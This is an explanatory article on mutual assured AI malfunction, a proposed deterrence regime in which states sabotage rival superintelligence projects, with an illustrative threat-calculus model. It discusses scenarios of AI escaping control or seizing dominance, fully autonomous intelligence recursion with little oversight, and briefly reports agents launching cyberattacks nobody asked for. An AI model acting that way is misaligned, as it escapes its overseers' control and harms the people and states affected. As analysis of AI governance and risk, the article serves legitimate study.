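# Why mutual assured AI malfunction treats a rival's controlled superintelligence as a threat

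## What mutual assured AI malfunction proposes

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between states. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, a government that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this threat should keep it from trying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The strategy also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening national competitiveness, but MAIM, its deterrence part, started the debate.

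In the argument for MAIM, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control. Losing control would endanger every country, including the builder, while keeping control would endanger the builder's rivals, because it could use the system against them. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere whichever outcome they expect. Warnings about AI usually focus on the loss of control, but under MAIM a project's success is also a threat.

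### Control and alignment, and for whom

In the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described superintelligence as a system far better than all the world's experts at practically any intellectual work, from weapons research to running a business. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer standard, roughly that of a typical person at intellectual tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines superintelligence by its use to whoever holds it, as AI that could substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for the question of sabotage, because a rival government worries about the strategic activities and would be little reassured if the system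 were weak at others.

Control is harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length seldom say what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control while another has lost it in the same situation.

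Other definitions are about the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what their system does.

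Suppose a superintelligence faithfully carries out one government's orders. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody has lost control, because the developers can still steer the system. By Chin and colleagues' measure, that government is in control, but a neighbour that can no longer defend its territory against the system has lost much of the control it had. The debate over MAIM mostly uses the report's narrower sense, in which loss of control means that no human or government can direct or stop the system. A controlled superintelligence is one that reliably does what the state holding it wants.

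An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal, the person or body it answers to, wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses the corresponding term "developer-aligned" for a system that pursues what its developers intend. Such alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since developers might use outside restraints to control a system with other aims. Developer alignment may also leave the system's users with less control. Similarly, between countries, whatever makes a system dependable for its own government can make it unresponsive to everyone else.

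An AI is always aligned with some particular party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly, and those parties often want different things. An AI that helped its government subdue a neighbouring country would be aligned with the government but badly misaligned with that country's people. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat what an AI agent owes its principal separately from what it owes the public. Proving that a superintelligence obeys its government therefore would not show that it is good for everyone.

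### The strategies its authors rejected

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. The first is to leave AI development unrestrained. The second is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers agree to stop before AI becomes too dangerous. The third is a state-run race for monopoly, often likened to the Manhattan Project, in which one country builds superintelligence first and dictates terms to the rest.

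Hendrycks opposed the monopoly plan partly because of timing. He told Frazier and colleagues that competition between the United States and China had become much closer, so a strategy that relied on a large American lead no longer looked robust. AI was also improving fast at tasks that need long reasoning, such as software engineering, and he wanted there to be "something lying around" when governments began to ask what to do. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary moratorium without a robust way to detect and stop violations. On this view, the threat of sabotage could make an agreement enforceable.

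Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, divide the possible futures differently. They describe a light-touch world much like the present one, a US national project that seeks control over AI worldwide, a global "off switch" leading to a halt, and a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, their name for arrangements like MAIM. In that regime, AI progress stalls without any cooperation because each country fears what the others would do if it pressed ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise presents MAIM as an alternative to racing, since mutual deterrence slows both states, whereas a racing state tries to slow its adversary and speed itself up.

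### Intelligence recursion

MAIM is meant above all to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. AI-assisted research that people still direct does not count as one.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with simple numbers. If one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, 10,000 copies of it would match the raw working pace of a million researchers, even before counting the time humans spend asleep. Progress would not be a million times faster, because experiments need computing time and some steps have to wait for others. But even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

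A simple example shows why this would alarm a country that is only slightly behind. If the leader is three months ahead and runs a tenfold recursion for six months while its rival continues at the ordinary pace, the leader gains sixty months of progress and the rival gains six. The gap grows from three months to fifty-seven. This assumes that the rival neither steals the results nor starts its own recursion. The inputs are also illustrative, and Hendrycks varies them. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he imagined 100,000 copies, compared with the 200 or so researchers he guessed OpenAI employed.

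Hendrycks and Khoja regard recursion as the most plausible path to dominance by one state. They also think it raises the risk that no state will control the result, because AIs would have broad freedom to design their successors with very little human oversight. How long a recursion would last matters a great deal for deterrence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest it would take months to years.

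### The escalation ladder

MAIM starts with one state finding out what another is doing. Hendrycks thinks the largest projects would be hard to hide, because satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

The watching state then has to judge whether the project is destabilizing, and not every dangerous capability is. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert skill in virology would give the great powers a reason to cooperate, because the main danger comes from rogue actors who could threaten them all. But AI that could locate an opponent's nuclear submarines, or a superintelligence that could design a working missile shield, might remove the opponent's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, and that prospect invites sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an intelligence recursion a useful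 red line, a threshold of conduct that a state says, or lets others infer, would provoke a response.

Once a project looks destabilizing, the rival threatens it. If the threat fails, the rival can take steps of rising severity, which strategists call an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues order the rungs roughly like this:

1. Espionage, to learn what the project is and how far it has got.
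2. Covert sabotage, which sets the project back without an open confrontation.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts the work in plain view.
4. Physical attack on data centres or the infrastructure that supports them.

Physical attack is the last resort, and Hendrycks has called it "pretty needless", given what a state could do short of it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use less severe measures to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. Where diplomacy has failed to make a red line clear, a state can use limited sabotage to signal that the other side has crossed one. A government that responds by fortifying its project diverts effort from research and confirms its rivals' suspicions.

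Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to accept transparency and inspection, and to avoid hardening AI development in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. The Center for AI Safety adds that data centres should be located away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider conflict. Barnett and Scher point out that security must fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups but poor enough for governments to see each other's progress and interrupt it. Rivals must also be able to detect and stop a project within its "breakout time", the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI in secret. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence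 would rest on missile strikes alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym MAIM alludes to MAD, mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each superpower kept enough weapons safe from surprise attack to destroy the other in retaliation, so neither could gain by striking first. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym largely for the allusion and that the two differ in many ways.

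The main difference between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction (MAD) is timing. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the danger has matured, even if it has suffered no harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it pre-emption, but strategists usually reserve that word for action against an imminent attack. "Preventive sabotage", the phrase in the Center for AI Safety's summary, fits better when the superintelligence may still be a year or more away.

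Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so the victim must know who struck. It also punishes the attacker without undoing the attack, so a leader might see little point in carrying it out once the missiles have landed. Sabotage comes before a rival's AI project succeeds, and it sets the project back even if nobody learns who was behind it. Because it removes the danger, a frightened government has a direct reason to go through with it.

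The same feature weakens MAIM as a deterrent. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues objected that a state loses essentially as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats tied to especially risky methods, such as recursion, would still push that government towards safer ones, and that it would have to spend resources on protecting the project. This reply is fair if the aim is to slow a rival and make it more careful, but less convincing if the aim is to stop anyone from trying.

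The trigger also differs, because sensors can detect a missile launch, whereas in MAIM states disrupt projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", as Hendrycks and Khoja put it. A laboratory that has harmed nobody can become a target because of what a foreign government expects its product to do later. Any demonstration of alignment would have to change that expectation among people who did not build the system and have little reason to trust those who did.

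### Description and recommendation

MAIM refers to two claims. The descriptive claim is that states are already in this standoff, or will be by default. The normative claim is that they should preserve it and make it more stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the descriptive claim with varying confidence. In the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*, they wrote that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. In the paper's question-and-answer section, they wrote only that the dynamic "may soon exist", and denied that they were advocating attacks. Hendrycks was more cautious still when he told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was discussing anything like this yet.

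As evidence, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the exposure of AI development to attack: hardware worth billions of dollars in large, conspicuous buildings, lax security at most laboratories and fragile supply chains for chips. This shows that states could sabotage a rival's project, but it is weaker evidence that they would, and critics doubt that governments would make such threats credible. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But Barnett and Scher, who list these cases, note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. They say only that such a regime "may be a default". The evidence supports this weaker version, in which powerful states have the means and a motive, better than the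 claim that the regime is already in place.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose MAIM as an alternative to what they expect without it, a "default regime of unstructured preemption" in which states strike on poor information. Shared red lines, a known escalation ladder and inspections are supposed to make that regime more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would forestall superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more verifiably stable arrangement. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, calls the result "a grim equilibrium".

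Someone can think the standoff likely without wanting it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They prefer a negotiated halt, under which they rate both risks as low. One of their reasons is that even if the United States and China could somehow credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, either might still rush to build superintelligence for the economic gains and end up with one that nobody can control.

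## The case that control by one state is itself a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues base the argument for MAIM on two ways a rival's project could end: "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened", and if it "retains control and the AI is powerful, survival is threatened". Other states therefore do not need to know which outcome to expect before they act.

Decision theorists call this pattern of reasoning the sure-thing principle. Someone who would sell a house whichever party won an election has no reason to wait for the count. A government watching a rival is in the same position if it believes that a state far ahead in AI could impose its will on every other state, and that nobody can count on that state to hold back.

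Much of the argument's strength comes from not needing an estimate of how likely a loss of control is. Under this reasoning, a foreign intelligence agency does not need to know whether a laboratory has solved alignment, which it may never learn.

The claim that a rival is a threat even if it keeps control of its AI depends on the condition "and the AI is powerful". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument from China's side: if American superintelligence would mean American domination of the world, China would rather risk war than accept it. A commenter defending MAIM below their article added that the danger lies in the gap in capability between the leader's AI and everyone else's. A very capable system would alarm a rival much less if the rival had one nearly as good.

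Some of MAIM's critics agree that a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the sabotage regime but shares the fears that a rival's superintelligence could subjugate other countries or endanger humanity once unleashed. He adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Barnett and Scher also think that either fear could motivate sabotage. The commentator thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, treats the first fear as independent of the second. He writes that even for readers who see no risk of extinction, the imminent arrival of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it.

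*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes controlled and uncontrolled superintelligence in terms from international relations. Scholars in that field call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped control, it might take the top place itself. In either case, a government lower in the hierarchy would lose its independence.

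MAIM assumes that great powers would not accept that loss in return for new medicines or faster growth, though some governments might. *Against racing to AGI* classifies the theory as a form of defensive realism, in which states put their survival and security first. Such a state would not trade its security for a share of the benefits, however large.

### What control would give

Hendrycks and Khoja begin with superweapons, their term for new weapons that would give their owner a huge advantage on the battlefield. A state with sole access to AI scientists and engineers better than any human might develop them quickly. Their examples are advanced missile defences, a new generation of drones, and cyberweapons that could cause widespread destruction. Even the defensive weapons would not reassure a rival, because a state with a working missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation.

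Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat its rivals in any non-nuclear conflict, but their nuclear arsenals would still protect them from conquest. A strategic monopoly is complete dominance, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power would have much more to fear from a strategic monopoly, because it could lose its government rather than only influence and perhaps some wars.

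Hendrycks and Khoja think that speed matters more than any particular weapon. Given time, a rival can study a new weapon and counter it. But suppose the leader fields a new generation of weapons every year and its rival needs three years to counter each one. By the time the rival can counter the first generation, it is facing the fourth. Stealing one design would help only for a while, because the leader's advantage is its ability to keep producing new ones.

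Hendrycks and colleagues compare the power of a state that alone had superintelligence to that of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. The comparison is loose, since the Spanish also had many thousands of indigenous allies and were helped by smallpox. Mazarr complains that the paper does not explain precisely how the new capabilities would upset the balance of power, beyond a general claim that AI favours attackers. Whether sole control would bring dominance is disputed, but the argument requires only that a rival believe dominance is likely enough and bad enough to give it a motive for sabotage. Mazarr himself says that perceptions will count for at least as much as reality.

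The same reasoning applies whichever state is ahead. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and conclude that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on its data centres. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly to an American project. Russia has less to gain from letting the race continue, because it has little chance of building superintelligence first.

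Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. They cite no evidence about Russian thinking, but the prediction is plausible. Unless it can be made binding, an assurance describes only what the present government intends, and the capability would remain after that government had changed its mind or left office. Mazarr wants the United States and China to exchange pledges of restraint, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

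Rendall and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a controlled system would stay peaceful. They argue that governments are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, and that the most powerful systems are likely to come from states that want more influence abroad. They warn that this competition for power may threaten catastrophe even if the system is aligned.

A weak competitor could be especially dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. This would be a reason to fear a well-defended project more than an exposed one.

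### Who is the aggressor

A state that sabotages another country's laboratories would ordinarily look like the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made roughly this charge against MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They described threatening to sabotage the development of superintelligence as "unilateral and coercive", a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

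Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of total dominance, not the threat to sabotage it, is unilateral and coercive. In their view, a state that makes such a threat is trying to preserve some balance of power. They say that Rehman and his co-authors have mistaken self-defence for aggression, and that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. They argue that the threat of sabotage can be proportionate because a bid for complete power might bypass the nuclear deterrent that now prevents catastrophe.

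The description "unilateral and coercive" is hard to dispute, because one state makes the threat without the other's consent and in order to change the other's behaviour. Self-defence is often unilateral and coercive too, so the disagreement is about whether the threat is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer works only if the threatened project really is a bid for dominance.

That is often unclear, because private companies run most frontier AI projects in the United States, largely to sell products. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect attitudes to change as security officials come to understand the stakes, much as nuclear deterrence came to seem normal to a generation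 whose parents would have found it absurd. They may be right, but a state that acted before attitudes changed would look like the attacker to most of the world.

The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article proposed a more workable test. An attempt at intelligence recursion would count as a bid for dominance because it could greatly widen a small lead, while other AI development, such as ordinary commercial progress, might not. The test depends on what a state is doing, so a rival does not have to guess at its motives.

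Even so, two states could both fail the test. If each believes the other is about to begin a recursion, each may begin its own as a precaution, and each can then claim to be the defender. A state that sabotages its rival and then continues its own project also can't convincingly claim self-defence, so the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja is strongest for a state that would accept the same limits on itself.

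Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, an arrangement he calls a mirror image of MAIM. He also thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by making the first strike part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the incentive to strike comes from superintelligence itself and would exist whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. If they are right, the two countries would be most tempted to break such a commitment when it mattered most.

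Proving that the system is aligned would do little to settle this dispute, because the accusation of aggression is about the government's aims. A state seeking dominance would need an obedient system even more than a state with modest aims would.

### The threat in numbers

A small model shows how much alignment could change a rival's decision. The model is this reference's own illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Take a project that will produce superintelligence unless somebody stops it. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control. Let U be the rival's loss if control fails, and D the rival's expected loss if control holds. Both losses are relative to a world in which nobody completes the project. The threat to the rival is then

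T = q × U + (1 − q) × D

D is an expected loss because the builder might never use its power. A value of 60 could mean a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 or a sure loss of 60. A believable promise of restraint would lower D.

The rival can leave the project alone, in which case it expects to lose T. Or it can attempt sabotage, which succeeds with probability s and costs C whether it succeeds or not. If the attempt fails, the threat remains. Its expected loss is then (1 − s) × T + C. Comparing the two shows that sabotage pays when

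s × T > C

or, equivalently, when T is greater than C ÷ s. With s = 0.5 and C = 20, the threshold is 40.

If U = 100 and D = 60, the rival fears a loss of control more than it fears domination. When q is 0.3, T is 30 + 42, or 72. If the builder then solves alignment completely, q falls to 0 and T falls to 60. The threat is a sixth smaller but still well above 40, so sabotage is still worthwhile for the rival.

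A rival with the opposite fears has U = 40 and D = 60. At q = 0.3, T is 12 + 42, or 54. When q falls to 0, T rises to 60. The same progress in alignment makes the project more threatening to this rival because it removes the chance of an outcome the rival considers less bad.

Rearranging the formula explains both results:

T = D + q × (U − D)

When alignment is perfect, the second term is zero and the threat equals D. Better alignment lowers the threat only if U is greater than D. Perfect alignment ends the case for sabotage only if D is no higher than the threshold, C ÷ s.

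The leader's allies may be in that position. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned about a recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. But an ally has less to fear from the leader's success. If its D is 20 and its U is 100, T is 44 at q = 0.3, which is above the threshold of 40, and 20 at q = 0, which is below it. The table compares the four cases using the same threshold.

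| Government | U | D | T at q = 0.3 | T at q = 0 | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that fears loss of control more | 100 | 60 | 72 | 60 | At both values of q |
| Rival that fears domination more | 40 | 60 | 54 | 60 | At both values of q |
| Rival that fears both equally | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | At both values of q |
| Ally of the leader | 100 | 20 | 44 | 20 | Only at q = 0.3 |

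The ally would also have other reasons not to attack a friend, and would lose much more than 20 by sabotaging the project. Even so, evidence of alignment reassures governments that already trust the builder's intentions more than it reassures the adversaries from whom the builder has most reason to expect sabotage.

A government may not consider U greater than D, even though a loss of control might kill everyone, while a conquered people might survive and one day recover its freedom. Leaders who care mainly about staying in power could regard the two outcomes as equally bad, because they would lose power in both. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China is likely to expect American domination to be bad for the country, "or at least a flourishing CCP [Chinese Communist Party] regime".

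U could also be low for a government that does not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Officials who expected the worst failure to be an expensive accident in the builder's own country would give U a small value. They might still take foreign military power seriously, since they have long experience of it, and would then be more worried if the builder made its system more reliable.

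### A race without sabotage

An existing model of the race treats domination quite differently. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses two states competing to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let p be the chance that the AI is aligned, V the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, R the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and I the leader's investment. (Tan writes D for the cost of catastrophe, but that letter has another meaning here.) The payoffs are:

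Leader: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × R − I

Follower: S × p × V − (1 − p) × R

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × p). Tan concludes that even an enormous shared risk would not deter states from racing, because a state that held back would suffer just as much from the other's failure.

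This supports the first half of the argument for MAIM, that waiting gives a rival no protection against the leader's mistakes. It also means that progress in alignment can make the race start sooner, because safer AI is more attractive to deploy. Suppose the follower gets nothing (S = 0) and the investment is 10. If p is 0.7, a state prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than about 14.3. If better alignment raises p to 1, that threshold falls to 10.

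Tan's formula and the accompanying discussion differ on the second half of the argument. In the discussion, the first state to succeed would effectively end the other's sovereignty in military, political and economic affairs. In the formula, a follower with no share of an aligned system's benefits receives zero, meaning it misses those benefits but suffers no further harm. This amounts to setting D at 0 in the threat formula, which leaves T = q × U. If U is 100, cutting q from 0.5 to 0 would then reduce the threat from 50 to 0, and alignment would solve the rival's problem. The MAIM argument depends on treating subjection to another state as a serious loss in its own right.

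Tan's model also gives states only two options, to lead or to follow. If the follower could sabotage the leader's project, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the follower's choice, because stopping the project would prevent both the catastrophe and its own domination. A larger potential catastrophe would then give it a stronger reason for sabotage, even though it has no effect on the decision to race. This may be why Tan finds that shared risk restrains no one, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to produce a standoff.

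### What the threat formula leaves out

The threat formula treats the cost of sabotage as fixed, but the victim may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose the direct cost of sabotage is 5 and retaliation would add 150. If the chance of retaliation is 10 per cent, C is 5 + 15, or 20, as before. At 20 per cent, C is 35 and the threshold rises from 40 to 70. For the rival with U = 100 and D = 60, sabotage is then worthwhile at q = 0.3, where T is 72, but not at q = 0, where T is 60. Alignment can therefore change the rival's decision when the choice is already close. The rival in this example still wouldn't feel safe, because a threat of 60 would remain.

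A builder could also raise the threshold by making its project harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, which would lower s in the formula. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and C stays at 20, the threshold rises to 80 and none of the governments in the table would attempt sabotage. They would still face the same threat, and a desperate government might turn to the more violent measures that Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

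Sabotage might also only delay a project, perhaps by a year, and s would then have to stand for the share of the threat that the attack removes on average. The value of a delay depends on how each side uses it. The rival could catch up, which would lower D, and the builder could do more safety research. In Tan's model the chance of misalignment shrinks exponentially as research continues, so doubling the research time would cut it from 0.3 to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). For the rival with U = 100 and D = 60, the threat would fall only from 72 to 63.6. But a government under attack might also hurry and cut its safety work, which would raise q.

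A rival could also partly succeed by stealing the system. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article said that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the capability gap. Theft would make the rival less afraid of domination, but it would also give a second government a system it might fail to control.

When a project has several rivals, each has to consider what the others will do. Suppose three states each face a loss of 72 from the project, and each can give up 20 to make one attempt to stop it, with a 0.2 chance of success. A state acting alone has an expected gain of 0.2 × 72, or 14.4, which is less than the 20 it gives up. If all three act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Each then gains about 35 for the 20 it gives up, so acting together is worthwhile. But if two are already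 committed, a third attempt raises the chance of success only from 0.36 to about 0.49. That increase is worth about 9 to the third state, so it would do better to leave the attempts to the other two. The project could therefore survive because each rival is waiting for another to act.

When rivals differ, a builder could reassure two of them and still face sabotage from a third with a high D and a low C. A demonstration of alignment would therefore have to satisfy the most frightened government capable of sabotage.

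Rivals will also act on their own estimate of q, which could be far from the truth or from the builder's estimate. In the first case in the table, an error of 0.1 in q changes T by only 4, because U and D are 40 apart. An error of 10 in D changes T by 7 when q is 0.3 and by 10 when q is 0. A mistake about the builder's intentions can thus matter more than a mistake about its engineering. For the ally, whose U and D are 80 apart, an error of 0.1 in q changes T by 8. If the ally disbelieved the proof of alignment and still put q at 0.3, it would estimate the threat at 44 when the true figure was 20.

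The formula also holds D fixed as q changes, but a government that trusted its system would probably give it more work, including military work it would never give an unreliable one. If D rose from 60 to 75 as q fell from 0.3 to 0, the threat would rise from 72 to 75, even for a rival that feared a loss of control most.

Perhaps the most important simplification is assuming that the project will reach superintelligence. If there is only an even chance of that, the threat halves to 36 at q = 0.3 and 30 at q = 0, and sabotage is not worthwhile in either case. At q = 0.3, sabotage becomes worthwhile once the rival thinks the project is more than about 56 per cent likely to succeed, and at q = 0 the threshold is about 67 per cent. With better alignment, the rival would therefore wait for stronger evidence that the project will succeed, at least for a time.

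Such evidence may be hard to get. AI Frontiers titled its critique of MAIM *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Rehman and colleagues warned that each side would scrutinize the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr). Waiting is also dangerous because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack. In the formula, s would fall to zero just as the rival became certain of the threat.

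## The case for one side building and controlling it first

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to stop the project or to build its own first. Racing to build it first has influential advocates in the United States. They want the right government to control superintelligence, and they see the danger as the wrong government getting it instead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) summarize the case for building superintelligence first before arguing against it. Advocates want a coalition of democracies to develop it first and use the advantage to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states armed with AI. They think a race is inevitable and hopes of cooperation may be dangerously naive. They present their aim as defensive, arguing that the United States must win to prevent an adversary from doing so.

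### The advocates in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) for one side building and controlling superintelligence first. He expected it to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moment without falling behind.

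Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal.

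That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a plan to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly, but the commission named only AGI, a lower standard. The difference affects how threatening the plan is. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would matter less and rivals could keep up.

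At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for a race was gaining influence in US politics but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. But according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the US had already begun to support companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow China down, starting with the export controls of October 2022.

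### Amodei's position in 2025 and 2026

Amodei has written about this repeatedly, and his position has shifted. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the new president could secure a "historic advantage" in AI for America and its allies. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable model, and Amodei responded with an essay supporting export controls on chips. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (Murrell, 2025) quotes his suggestion that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to make better ones. It also notes that he wrote only that the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead.

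In January 2026 he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). In the same essay he called AI companies the next tier of risk, since they control large data centres and have the greatest expertise in using the models. A policy paper Anthropic published in May argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task was to avoid wasting their large advantage in computing power.

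Amodei changed his mind about speed that September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it took on more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

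*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei and explains that, in his view, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, Amodei warned, they would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

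That second warning is the argument behind MAIM, made from the American side. Proof that a Chinese system was aligned would not reassure Amodei, since he would still fear what its owners could do with it. He would presumably say that democracies deserve more trust than autocracies. Beijing is unlikely to agree, so proof that an American system was aligned would probably not reassure China either.

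*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. But he also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is close to what *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, calls an intelligence recursion. A country that observed this limit would give up the fastest known route to the dominance that Aschenbrenner described.

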